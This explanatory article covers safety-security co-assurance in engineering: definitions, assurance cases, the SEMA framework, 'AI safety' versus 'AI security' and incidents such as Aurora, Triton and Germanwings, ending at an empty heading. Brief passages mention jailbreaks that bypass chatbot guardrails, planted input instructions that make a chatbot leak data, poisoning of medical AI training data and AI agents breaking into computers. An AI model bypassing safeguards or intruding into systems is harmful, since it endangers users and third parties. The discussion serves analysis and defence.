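# Safety-security co-assurance and the joint analysis of safety and security

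## What are safety, security and co-assurance?

Safety-security co-assurance means justifying that a system is both acceptably safe and acceptably secure, using arguments and evidence that account for how each property affects the other. Engineers developed it for aircraft, cars, medical devices, industrial plants and nuclear sites, where a computer fault can injure people and an intruder who gains access to the computer may be able to as well. They now also apply it to systems that contain AI.

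Usually, one group of specialists studies how a system could hurt someone by accident (safety), and another studies how somebody could attack it (security). Everyday language does little to distinguish the two. German, as Spiekermann points out, has the single word *Sicherheit* for both properties, and Spanish has *seguridad*. Engineers therefore rely on definitions from technical standards, though these also vary.

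### The basic terms

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. *Assuring Safety and Security*, a doctoral thesis by Johnson (2020), takes the core of this definition from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. No useful system is free of all risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Menon and Vidalis explain that the governing rule in the UK is to keep safety risk as low as reasonably practicable. The definition doesn't specify a cause of harm, so in principle it covers sabotage, but safety engineers have mostly had accidents in mind.

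Security is the protection of a system and its assets against deliberate, hostile action. An asset is anything of value to its owner, so security covers a wider range of losses than safety does. According to University of York guidance on robots and autonomous systems, security work often concentrates on lost data or money. Specialists commonly divide security into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (outsiders cannot alter the data) and availability (the system responds when its users need it).

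Air traffic control illustrates the remaining terms. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions of its surroundings. The accident to avoid is a mid-air collision, but a collision also depends on things the control system cannot govern, such as whether the pilots are looking out of the window. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993), a survey of how different engineering traditions treat critical computer systems, therefore places the hazard one step earlier, when two aircraft come closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. If someone on the ground could broadcast false aircraft positions, that possible hostile action would be a threat (the word can also mean the person who might take it). A receiver that accepts position reports without checking who sent them has a vulnerability, a weakness that a hostile party can exploit.

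Risk combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. Engineers often calculate it as a product:

risk = severity × likelihood

The formula works less well for attacks than for a valve that fails at a known rate. The likelihood of an attack depends on the attacker's motives and skill, and a new kind of attack has no record from which to estimate its likelihood.

### One message, two problems

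*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between safety and security with an example. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, along with a checksum S = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule (CRC stands for cyclic redundancy check). Bob receives *m′*, which may differ from *m*, computes CRC(*m′*) and compares the result with S. If noise has scrambled the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. With a 32-bit checksum, a message garbled completely at random passes the check about once in 2³² cases, or roughly one in four billion.

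Suppose an adversary, Eve, controls the line. She replaces *m* with her own message, computes its checksum by the same public rule, and sends both. Bob's comparison then always succeeds. The one in four billion chance that a false message passes applied only to errors caused by noise. With Eve on the line, a false message is certain to pass, even though the equipment hasn't changed.

Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*), whose value depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Without *k*, Eve cannot produce the right code for her substitute message. The code also detects noise, but somebody has to distribute and renew the keys. If Bob's key is out of date, he will reject genuine messages, which is serious if one of them is an order to stop a machine.

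An accidental fault can defeat a security mechanism, just as an adversary can defeat a checksum. Rushby describes weapons whose release required many independent cryptographic codes, which seemed to put the probability of inadvertent authorisation below 2⁻⁴²⁹. However, the programmers had written the comparison so that it would accept any code if a single bit in the processor stuck at zero. The figure covered only the chance of producing the right codes by chance, and did not account for a fault in the circuit that checked them.

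### Having one property without the other

Lin and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but open to remote hacking, and a medical AI system that resists data breaches but is unsafe because of its biases. As in the medical example, a system can meet its specification exactly and still hurt people if the specification is wrong, and protecting the system against intruders won't correct that.

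A car that a stranger with a laptop can steer into a wall may count as safe if safety covers only accidental causes of harm, but not if it covers all causes. Martyn Thomas raised this difficulty on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, asking how software could be safe but not secure, unless it had no safety function at all. Ladkin (2017), in *"Security Risk" and Probability*, replied with a constructed example in which a perfect, invulnerable safety function runs beside a separate loop. The loop prints private data on a public website whenever somebody presses a key on a device with no physical connection to the safety function. It leaks secrets but cannot affect the safety function. Unless releasing those secrets would itself get someone hurt, the program is insecure but safe under either definition. The example is artificial, but it shows that software with a safety function can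 be safe without being secure.

### What an assurance case contains

Nobody can tell whether a system is safe or secure by inspecting the finished product alone, so regulators and buyers may ask for an assurance case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Safety cases and security cases are both kinds of assurance case.

The safety case for an insulin pump, for example, starts with the claim that the pump is acceptably safe for adults with diabetes to wear at home. The argument explains why a sceptical reader should accept that claim. The manufacturer might argue that it has identified the hazards (the pump delivers too much insulin, or too little, or stops without an alarm) and has dealt with every one. This argument splits the top claim into smaller claims, one for each hazard, and those may split again. One of them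 could be that a corrupted command cannot cause an overdose. Evidence supports the claims at the lowest level. For this claim, it might be a record of a test in which engineers sent the pump 100,000 commands containing random errors and the pump's checksum caught them all.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from one to the other. In the pump's case, one defeater is that the list of hazards may be incomplete. Another is that the test used random errors, so it supports the smaller claim only if nobody sends the pump a forged command with a correct checksum.

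A case can be argued hazard by hazard. Many manufacturers instead argue from compliance, saying that their product is acceptable because they followed a recognised standard. Johnson regards the hazard-by-hazard approach as more direct because it deals with the risks of a particular system in a particular setting, but it also requires far more knowledge of that setting. Some safety engineers add a second document, a confidence argument, which explains why a reader should trust the case and where its evidence is limited.

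Security cases borrow their form from safety cases, which ISO 26262 requires for road vehicles. A newer automotive standard, ISO/SAE 21434, introduces the equivalent for security. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) cautions that "acceptably secure" has no single meaning, and that companies may define it by their own internal policies. A security case must therefore specify the level of security to be shown before anyone can judge whether its argument succeeds.

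### Joint analysis and co-assurance

A manufacturer has to identify risks before it can argue that it has dealt with them. Joint analysis, also called co-analysis, is any method that identifies or evaluates hazards and threats together. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) reviews several such methods. In one of them, SAHARA, safety and security staff hold a structured brainstorming session together, using prompt words for attacks as well as the usual ones for failures. The session produces a set of findings on which faults or intrusions could cause each hazard and how serious it would be.

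Co-assurance uses such findings and also covers the justification: who accepted which risk and on what evidence, whether the safety argument still holds after the security team has changed the design, and whether it will hold after the next software update. The last of these is the hardest to establish in practice. Johnson and Kelly observe that several major security patches can appear in less time than it takes to perform one of these analyses, and that nobody has a clear way to feed new threat information into a finished analysis without re-evaluating the entire system. A project's justification can therefore be months out of date even if its joint analysis was excellent.

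Two teams can also co-assure a system without a shared method of analysis. Each keeps its own techniques and documents but gives the other specified information at agreed moments. Johnson and Kelly call this independent co-assurance, and they call the agreed moments synchronisation points. Johnson also holds that every safety-related system has a co-assurance argument, whether or not anyone has recorded it. This is hard to dispute, because if a safety case never mentions attackers, its conclusion rests on the unstated claim that attackers make no difference.

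### How the two professions met

Safety and security engineers long had little reason to talk to each other. Safety engineers worked backwards from events they feared. Fault tree analysis, one of their main tools, came out of efforts in the 1960s to prevent the accidental launch of a Minuteman missile. Computer security began with keeping secrets. In the early model of Bell and La Padula, a program may read data only at or below its own classification level and write only at or above it, so that secret information cannot pass to a lower level. This rule does not address whether the data are correct or whether the computer responds in time. Rushby found that security researchers had paid less attention to integrity than to disclosure, and even less to denial of service. As far as he knew, designers of secure systems did not use hazard analysis.

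By then the relation between the fields had become a topic of its own. Burns, McDermid and Dobson published *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* in 1992, and a year later Rushby called the relationship "much debated". In *The Integration of Safety and Security Requirements*, Eames and Moffett (1999) examined the requirements specifications of an air traffic control system to see what goes wrong when the two disciplines write their requirements independently. The main obstacles to integrating the two were separate system models, different document structures, interactions between requirements, and processes that ran in isolation.

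Physical separation once made security a less pressing concern for safety in industrial plants. A safety instrumented system monitors a process, such as a chemical reaction, and shuts it down when it leaves its safe range. Control Global's trade press article *Safety and security* describes how these systems, once totally isolated, are increasingly connected to control networks that reach the outside world. While the safety system is intact, an intruder in the ordinary controls should be able to cause nothing worse than a shutdown, but an intruder who reaches the safety system can remove that protection. In *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*, Paul (2015) says that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, changed a discipline that had traditionally left out malevolent behaviour.

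The Aurora test of 2007 illustrates a kind of risk that safety and security professionals could both miss. Researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory attacked a 27-tonne power generator. Protective relays normally prevent a generator from connecting to the grid when the two are out of phase, because the mismatch puts enormous stress on the machine. The attack produced that mismatch, and within four minutes the generator had jolted, poured out smoke and exploded. Johnson stresses that a safety measure had provided the way in. One analyst concluded that Aurora was an electrical event and not a cyber one. That is a fair description of the physics, but it could lead a security team to overlook the risk. Aurora is an example of an interaction risk, which arises because a safety condition and a security condition affect each other, and part of its causal chain lies outside each team's area.

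### Why keep two words

Even when safety and security are this entangled, engineers would lose something if they dropped the distinction and spoke only of risk. *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (Asplund, McDermid and colleagues, 2018) describes a lightly disguised case from shipping that shows what. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, in which computers act on physical processes.) Security engineers found that anyone aboard a vessel could switch its engines into a mode that temporarily raised efficiency but wore them out over time. They proposed a user name and password, with a lockout after repeated errors. Safety engineers objected that the crew might need that mode in an emergency, when a frightened person mistypes. They suggested a physical lock on the door of the room instead. The security engineers accepted this, even though no record would show who had changed the mode.

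The two teams rated the options as follows, giving the probability of an adverse event first and its impact second.

| Option | Security rating | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leave access open | High, high | Low, low |
| Require a password | Low, low | High, high |
| Lock the room | Medium, medium | Low, low |

Analysts can study how safety and security interact only if they first distinguish the two. On a single scale of risk, open access and the password score the same, because each has one pair of high ratings and one pair of low ratings. Only separate columns for safety and security show that the password would have protected the engines in a way that endangered the crew.

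## Where should the line between safety and security be drawn?

Separating safety from security is useful only if people agree on what belongs in each, and they often don't. Some distinguish them by intent, treating accidents as a safety matter and malicious acts as a security matter. Some distinguish them by direction, so that safety covers harm the system does to its surroundings and security covers harm the surroundings do to the system. Others distinguish them by what needs protection, with human life under safety and assets and information under security. A burst pipe that scalds a passer-by is a safety matter under all three criteria. How a hacked car is classified depends on the criterion used, and the classification can affect which specialists take the case, how they work and who is liable.

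### Intent, direction and what needs protection

Engineers have mostly used intent to draw the line. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that nuclear negotiators separated safety from security on this basis. The criterion reflects a real difference between causes, since a burglar might change plans in response to a better alarm, while corrosion doesn't adapt to protective measures. But investigators may not know whether anyone acted maliciously until they have finished their work, and sometimes not even then.

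Qi and colleagues start by distinguishing safety from security by the direction of harm. For them, safety typically means preventing a system from harming the outside world, and security means protecting the system from harm and exploitation by malicious outsiders. The word "malicious" makes their definition of security depend on intent as well as direction. By direction alone, a lightning strike on a data centre would be a security event, because it comes from outside and damages the system. Direction also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A careless driver is outside the system if the system is only the car, but inside it if the system includes the driver.

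The third criterion is what needs protection. *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems* (Kavallieratos, Katsikas and Gkioulos, 2020), a survey of 68 methods, describes security engineering as managing risks to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and safety engineering as managing risks to the system, humans and the environment. An observer can often apply this criterion at once, because an injury is visible even when its cause is not. However, the two lists overlap. For example, the integrity of a brake controller's software matters mainly because lives depend on it. The term "assets", read literally, also includes people.

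*System Security*, an entry by Winstead, Chan and Willett in an online handbook of systems engineering, defines security as freedom from conditions that may lead to the loss of assets with undesired consequences. That definition doesn't require an attacker, so a flood in a server room would count as a security problem.

### The SEMA framework

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, reviewed existing definitions of safety and security and proposed a way to make the differences between those definitions explicit. SEMA stands for System, Environment, Malicious and Accidental. The framework classifies risks by intent (malicious or accidental) and by direction (from the system to its environment, from the environment to the system, or within the system itself). This gives six categories, each with its own name.

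| | Malicious cause | Accidental cause |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings harm the system | Defence | Robustness |
| System harms itself | Self-protection | Reliability |
| System harms its surroundings | Safeguards | Containment ability |

At a power station, for example, defence includes keeping outside hackers away from the control network, and robustness includes withstanding a flood. Self-protection includes stopping an employee from sabotaging the turbines, and reliability includes keeping a worn relay from damaging them. Preventing the release of something poisonous is a matter of safeguards if a saboteur tries to cause it, and of containment ability if a pipe cracks.

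Someone who separates safety from security by intent would call the table's whole right-hand column safety and its whole left-hand column security. Someone who separates them by direction would call the bottom row safety and the top row security, and would have no ready answer for the middle row. The two would agree about defence and containment ability but give opposite answers for robustness and safeguards, so a flood and a sabotaged release are better test cases for a proposed definition than a hacker or a cracked pipe.

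Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet used the framework to compare definitions from the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. A grid engineer and a nuclear engineer can therefore agree that a plant must be "secure" but mean different cells of the framework by it.

SEMA helps translate between usages but doesn't settle which is best. It leaves out what needs protection, so theft of a payroll file and theft of an alarm system's plans go in the same cell. Users still have to agree on the system's boundary. They may also need more than one cell for a single event, because an attack on a system can cause that system to harm someone else.

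### Five events, three criteria

The following table applies each criterion to five events. The interlock in the fourth event is a device that stops a machine from running while its guard is open.

| Event | By intent | By direction | By what needs protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pressure sensor sticks, and a tank bursts and injures a passer-by | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| An intruder disables a car's brakes remotely, and the car hits a pedestrian | Security | Security, then safety | Safety |
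| An outsider copies patient records from a hospital's server | Security | Security | Security |
| An operator bypasses an interlock to save time, and the machine injures a visitor | Safety, since there is no malice | Safety if the operator is part of the system; otherwise security, then safety | Safety |
| A diagnostic model misses a disease more often in one group because its training data included few of them | Safety | Safety | Safety |

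The verdicts differ for the brake and the shortcut. If intent decides, the hacked brake goes to security specialists, who would look for how the intruder got in. It goes to crash investigators if the test is what needs protection, and they would examine the vehicle and ask why it couldn't stop. Each group could miss half the explanation. The security specialists might close the entry point without asking why a single command could disable the brakes at speed, and the crash investigators might replace a brake unit that had carried out its command correctly. Kavallieratos and colleagues describe UFoI-E, a method for studying how a threat in the flow of information can set off a hazard in the flow of energy. This corresponds to the two-part verdict in the direction column.

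Whether an event counts as a safety or a security matter can depend on how a company words the distinction. Suppose an operator bypasses an interlock because it slows the job, acting deliberately but meaning no harm. If the company contrasts "accidental" with "deliberate", the bypass is a security matter, and the investigation may concentrate on the operator's misconduct. If it contrasts "accidental" with "malicious", the bypass stays with safety engineers, who are more likely to ask why the interlock made the job so slow. Like an attacker, though, a hurried operator may find a way round a new guard, so last year's accident rate is a poor guide to what happens after the company adds one.

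All three criteria classify the biased diagnosis as a safety matter, but only because the table gives its cause. Someone could have planted false examples in the training data, an attack that Lin and colleagues list among the security threats to medical AI. The intent criterion would then make it a security matter, although patients would suffer the same missed diagnoses. An investigator who assumed the bias was accidental might gather more data from the same source without checking who could have altered it.

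It therefore seems sensible to assign a new case by its visible harm, since that is known first, and to bring in both kinds of specialist until somebody has established the cause. Intent then becomes important for choosing methods. Qi and colleagues describe the difference as one between minimising average loss and minimising the worst loss an adversary can inflict:

safety: choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ, x) over inputs x drawn from D

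security: choose θ to minimise the maximum of L(θ, x) over inputs x in A

Here θ is the system's adjustable settings, and L(θ, x) is the loss, or how bad the system's response to input x is. D is the distribution of inputs in ordinary use, and A is the set of inputs an attacker could supply. Suppose a system for reading road signs misreads one image in 10,000, and each error counts as a loss of 1. Its average loss over D is 0.0001, but its maximum loss over A is 1 if an attacker can find one of the misread images, because the attacker can then show it to the camera every time.

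The same product can do well on safety and badly on security, or the reverse. Qi and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made an image classifier substantially more robust to common image corruptions. A safety engineer would be right to keep that defence, even though a security researcher would be right to call it broken.

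Classifying a problem as safety or security can also affect legal and institutional responsibility. Qi and colleagues write that in the United States, a company that released a model without guardrails might be liable for the resulting harm. If the company had followed best practice and users had deliberately bypassed its guardrails, a court might find that the users' actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. In a comparison of nuclear safety and security, the French radiation protection institute IRSN gives operators the primary responsibility but distinguishes the State's role in safety from its role in security.

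### "AI safety" and "AI security"

In AI, the word "safety" has a different history. Lin and colleagues trace the field of AI safety to worries, prominent from the mid-2000s, about hypothetical machines far more capable than people. The aim was to protect humanity from such machines, so "safety" was a natural word. As researchers turned to existing systems, they began to use the word in different ways. Qi and colleagues note that Amodei and colleagues wrote mainly about accidents in 2016 and treated security as a neighbouring field, while Hendrycks and colleagues later included many security problems in AI safety. Others have instead made safety a part of security.

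Lin and colleagues propose drawing the line by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience that preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability under intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. For example, a chatbot that gives false medical advice because of gaps in its training has a safety problem, while one that leaks confidential data because an attacker planted instructions in its input has a security problem.

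The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Lin and colleagues discuss, draws the line differently. It treats preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety, and limits security to resilience against technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. This is close to the direction criterion. A criminal who breaks into a model raises a security problem, but using the model to hurt someone else is a safety problem.

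In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or to carry out cyberattacks. Under its old name, the institute had published definitions that Qi and colleagues considered compatible with their own, in which security means protecting the AI system. But someone may be able to get a model's help with a weapon without attacking the model. Much of the institute's work therefore counts as safety under the criterion of direction, and the new name fits it only under the criterion of intent. In a government announcement, "security" also suggests national security, which concerns whose interests are at stake and matches none of the three criteria.

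Qi and colleagues care more about whether risk management covers both sets of objectives than about which definition people adopt. They describe academics who call for "AI safety" regulation and take it to include defence against attackers, while policymakers read the term more narrowly and leave that defence out. Research funders have drawn a similar line. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries, while a separate programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded this research. The division does no harm if both programmes exist, but a country that copied only the first would have a gap in its security research.

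Qi and colleagues also apply the distinction to a dispute about jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a chatbot's guardrails. Critics say that a jailbroken model's instructions for making a bomb are naive and impractical, so the attack poses little danger. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a property the system was supposed to have, and that an attacker has broken it. Both sides can be right, since the security failure is complete even if the resulting danger is small. The failure is worth studying now because the same weakness in a more capable model could do more damage.

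### Misuse by an authorised user

Intent is less useful for separating safety from security when the person misusing a system is authorized to use it. Suppose a paying customer asks a chatbot for a letter that will trick pensioners out of their savings, and the chatbot writes one. The customer hasn't stolen a password or tried to get round a filter. This is hard to classify as a security failure under Lin and colleagues' definition, because there is no clear attack on the system's data, algorithms or operations, and its confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact. Their definition of safety concerns unintended harm, and the customer intended this harm but the developer didn't. The case is therefore a safety failure if the developer's intention is the one that counts, but neither definition clearly covers it if the customer's is.

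Elsewhere, Lin and colleagues classify preventing the intentional misuse of chatbots for disinformation or malicious code as security, but avoiding the generation of inherently harmful instructions as safety. The fraudulent letter could fall under either. In their main example of deliberate misuse, an attacker forces a chatbot to bypass its safety filters, and that bypass makes it a security case as much as the attacker's bad intention does.

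Security specialists already deal with threats from authorised people. The list of threat sources that Asplund and colleagues use includes insiders, trusted insiders and privileged insiders. A nurse who uses a valid login to read a neighbour's medical records without a reason breaches confidentiality, and a security team would recognise the problem immediately. The fraudulent letter is harder to place because the victims are outside the system and the system has lost nothing. It is a safety matter if the line depends on the direction of harm, but it might be a security matter if the line depends on what needs protection, since the pensioners lose money. However, the usual definition of safety covers property too.

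A user's purpose can also be unclear. Qi and colleagues call this a grey area and mention casual users who give a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or amusement, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A fraudster, a novelist and a tester could all type the same request for a fraudulent letter. The developer often can't tell them apart, and has to decide in advance how the chatbot will respond.

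The intent criterion works better if designers ask whether anybody will choose inputs in order to produce a harmful result, and try something else when the first attempt fails. Some users of a public chatbot clearly will, so its developers need security methods whatever any one user intends. This version of the criterion also avoids some of the difficulty with AI agents that break into computers without a human attacker, because it depends on how the source of harm behaves and doesn't require malice.

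### One word or two

There is a reasonable case for a single umbrella term. The pedestrian is hurt whether a hacker or a worn part disabled the brakes, and a body responsible for preventing such injuries shouldn't have to establish malice before it can act. Borderline cases such as the fraudulent letter are also less likely to be overlooked if one department handles both safety and security. Lin and colleagues, who want a sharp distinction for technical work, accept that a broad sense of "AI safety" can be useful in public discussion and in high-level policy that aims to reduce every kind of risk.

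The objection to using one word for both safety and security is that people can easily forget one field's methods. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, observe that safety engineering and cyber security have complementary aims but typically use different techniques, risk assessment methods and cultural approaches. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation could call its model "safe" after measuring only how often ordinary users received harmful answers, or could reject a cheap filter because a determined attacker would get past it, even though the filter would prevent many accidents.

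They also counted words in the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 language model and found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", and none of the five dealt with the security of AI. This is weak evidence on its own, since a developer can study attacks under the heading of safety. Their example from medicine is stronger. American makers of medical devices already had to follow a general risk management framework, but the Food and Drug Administration still needed to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they explicitly considered cybersecurity.

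An umbrella term does little harm in the name of an institution or a policy, provided that the people working under it state which accidents and attackers they have considered. It is riskier in a test report or an international agreement. In a nuclear example from Qi and colleagues, the United States often found it easier to share safety technology with other countries than security techniques, because security details could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Chinese (*anquan*), Russian (*bezopasnost*), German and Spanish each use one word for both safety and security, so negotiators had to specify which kind of help was on offer.

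## How can one property help, harm or depend on the other?

However a company divides safety from security, a measure taken for one can affect the other. Engineers commonly sort these effects into four relations: conditional dependence, mutual reinforcement, antagonism and independence. *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Piètre-Cambacédès and colleagues, 2015) made the scheme widely known. Kriaa's doctoral thesis, *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems* (2016), credits it to her co-author Piètre-Cambacédès, who also helped create the SEMA framework.

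The usual example is a locked door, which keeps intruders out but can trap people inside during a fire. Most writers use it only to illustrate antagonism between safety and security, but a door with an electronic lock that releases when the fire alarm sounds can illustrate all four relationships.

| Relation | Meaning | The locked door |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | One property holds only if the other does | People can get out in a fire only if nobody has tampered with the electronic release |
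| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one property also serves the other | The lock records who goes in and out, which helps guards to notice an intruder and firefighters to work out who is still inside |
| Antagonism | A measure for one property works against the other | The lock keeps burglars out and can keep people in |
| Independence | A measure for one property leaves the other unchanged | A luminous exit sign helps people to find the door in smoke and makes no difference to a burglar |

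### The relations in practice

Conditional dependence usually means that safety depends on security. In Kriaa's example, someone who alters sensor readings can stop a safety system from protecting a plant in an accident. Security can also depend on safety. After an accident, control screens may prioritise safety alarms, so operators miss a warning about an intruder. Kavallieratos and colleagues add that an uncontrolled disaster can weaken an organisation's defences and tempt opportunists.

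Mutual reinforcement is attractive because it saves money. A designer can use one message authentication code, like Alice's, against both noise and attackers instead of adding a separate checksum. Event logs help the security team detect attacks and the safety team anticipate accidents. But a measure that reinforces safety in one respect may harm it in another, as the authentication code does when an expired key blocks an order to stop. The four labels are therefore more reliable when applied to a measure's individual effects than to the measure as a whole.

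Kriaa argues that independence is worth establishing because people too readily assume that a safety assessment will also find security risks. Her example is redundancy. Suppose a plant has two identical controllers. Either can do the job alone, and each breaks down on one day in 1,000. If the breakdowns are unrelated, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. The second controller therefore makes the plant much safer, but it does not protect against an attacker who knows a flaw in that model of controller, because both units have the flaw.

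### Stricter definitions

Short definitions like those in the table leave room for disagreement. *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes safety and security as independent when neither takes account of its influence on the other. This describes how the analysts work. Any effect that explosion-proofing has on security remains even if the safety team ignores it.

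Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, tried to be more exact by defining the relations between undesirable events. For them, events A and B are independent if neither reinforces the other and

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

The two controllers satisfy the equation if they break down at random. Suppose instead that each is down on one day in 1,000 because an attacker uses the shared flaw to disable both at once. P(A and B) is then one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the product. Two engineers could therefore both use "independent" correctly and draw opposite conclusions about these controllers. The second controller is independent of security in Kriaa's sense, because adding it doesn't change security, but the two controllers' failures are not independent in the sense used by Kolb and colleagues.

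Antagonism is harder to pin down. Kolb and colleagues call A and B antagonistic with respect to C if at least one of them always occurs because of C. Read literally, this excludes the locked door, which traps nobody unless there is a fire. A version they give for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some events change the probability of others, fits the door better:

P(someone is trapped | locked) > P(someone is trapped | unlocked)

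P(an intruder enters | unlocked) > P(an intruder enters | locked)

Together, the inequalities mean that locking the door raises one risk and lowers the other. To choose a lock, a designer also needs to know how much each risk changes and which harm is worse. The methods in use in 2021 offered little help with that choice. Kolb and colleagues examined 14 ways of modelling safety and security together, including attack-fault trees, which combine accidental failures and attack steps in one diagram. None had introduced a new construct for representing interactions between the two properties or a new measure of their dependencies. Three years later, Sun and colleagues found only limited work on identifying and resolving such conflicts in industrial systems, and judged that several methods claiming to help were not really designed to do so.

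### The Germanwings cockpit door

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 was alone in the cockpit of an Airbus A320 when he set the autopilot to descend. The French air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its final report a year later that he had done this deliberately and had kept the cockpit door locked. The captain had left the cockpit and could not get back in. The cockpit recorder picked up heavy blows on the door, which held. All 150 people on board died when the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps.

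After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation authorities required reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. The designers also considered that the pilots might collapse behind such a door. Cabin crew could enter an emergency code, and the door would open after a delay unless somebody in the cockpit refused. The designers included the power to refuse because a hijacker might force the code out of a flight attendant. The door therefore had a lock for security, a release for safety, and an override on the release for security, so whoever was in the cockpit had final control over entry.

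The crash shows that a security measure can block a rescue even when its designers have foreseen the need for one. But it is not a pure conflict between safety and security. If intent is what distinguishes the two, the crash was itself a security event, since a trusted insider caused it deliberately. The safety engineers had planned for an unconscious pilot, in which case nobody would have refused the code and the door would have opened. The design failed because it assumed that any threat would come from the cabin.

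The crash also doesn't show that reinforced doors do more harm than good. Nobody can count the hijackings they have deterred, and one crash isn't enough to estimate the harm they do. It isn't certain that the captain could have saved the aircraft if he had got in, although the descent lasted about ten minutes. The BEA's recommendations dealt mainly with pilots' medical fitness, including when a doctor should break confidentiality. Within days of the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency had recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, which didn't require changing the door.

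### Triton

In 2017 part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down unexpectedly, and investigators found malware aimed at its safety instrumented system, which handles emergency shutdowns. An attacker had reached one of the safety system's workstations and tried to reprogram the controllers. Some of them then went into a failsafe state, which stopped the process. The security company FireEye, whose subsidiary Mandiant responded to the incident, described the malware in December 2017 and named it Triton. It reported that the controllers went into the failsafe state because a code comparison between redundant processing units failed.

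Triton is a clear example of conditional dependence. The safety system could protect the plant only while its own software was intact, and no one could have predicted the tampering from a record of the system's past breakdowns. The incident is also an example of reinforcement, because a check between redundant units, a standard precaution against faults, exposed an intruder. This was partly luck, since a more careful attacker might have altered the controllers without causing a mismatch.

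The shutdown injured nobody, so what the attacker could have achieved can only be inferred. FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the attacker had been developing the ability to cause physical damage and had stopped the plant by mistake. Disabling a safety system doesn't cause an explosion by itself, because the process also has to become dangerous, either by chance or because somebody makes it so. Triton shows that an attacker can reach the last layer of protection in a working plant, but a safety engineer can't use it to estimate how often this will happen or how likely it is to cause injuries.

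### When the safety response creates the opening

In both incidents, a decision or a failure in security affected safety. Researchers have paid less attention to how a safety response can make an attack possible. The door is again the simplest example. If the lock releases when the fire alarm sounds, a burglar can get in by setting off the alarm, which Kolb and colleagues mention as a common way of exploiting safety features. Kriaa repeats a story about a luxury car, from an unnamed European maker, that unlocked its doors after a rollover so that the occupants could escape. The car detected a rollover by the weight on its roof, and thieves discovered that they could unlock it by jumping there. The story has been retold several times and is better as an illustration than as evidence. In both examples, the safety feature worked as its designers had intended, so a test for faults would have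 found nothing wrong.

Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, look for openings of this kind in industrial plants. When something goes wrong, staff may reconnect a computer, put equipment into maintenance mode or open a temporary link for diagnosis. An intruder already elsewhere in the network may then be able to reach a machine that was previously out of reach. Podder and colleagues call this "safety-response-induced lateral movement". Lateral movement is the security term for an intruder's progress from one computer to another. They argue that earlier models left this out because they treated the safety response as the end of the incident.

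Their method joins three kinds of model. An attack graph records what an attacker needs for each step and what the step changes. A fault tree shows how failures combine and escalate. An event tree starts from a fault and works forward through a fixed sequence of barriers, such as an alarm, an operator's check or an automatic shutdown. For each barrier, the analyst follows what happens if it operates and what happens if it doesn't.

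All three use one list of statements about the plant's devices, and the state of the plant, *s*, is the set of statements that are currently true. Every attack step, fault and barrier has preconditions *P*, statements it makes true, *A*, and statements it makes false, *D*. A barrier has two versions of *A* and *D*, one for each outcome. A step can occur only if everything in *P* is already in *s*, and the state afterwards is

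s′ = (s \ D) ∪ A

which means "take away *D*, then add *A*".

The door example shows why the third model, the event tree, is necessary. The starting state is {burglar in lobby, door locked}. The attack graph has a step "enter the room", which requires "door unlocked", and a step "set off the alarm", which adds "alarm sounding". Nothing in the attack graph or the fault tree makes "door unlocked" true, so the room is unreachable with those two models alone. The event tree adds the building's response to an alarm, which replaces "door locked" with "door unlocked" when "alarm sounding" is true. The burglar can then enter the room by setting off the alarm.

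A plant has too many combinations to follow by hand, so Podder and colleagues translate the model into a form that a planner can search. A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, which here is a specified failure. They prove that every plan corresponds to a path in the model and every path to a plan, but the planner cannot find a path that depends on a connection left out of the model.

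### The simulated chemical plant

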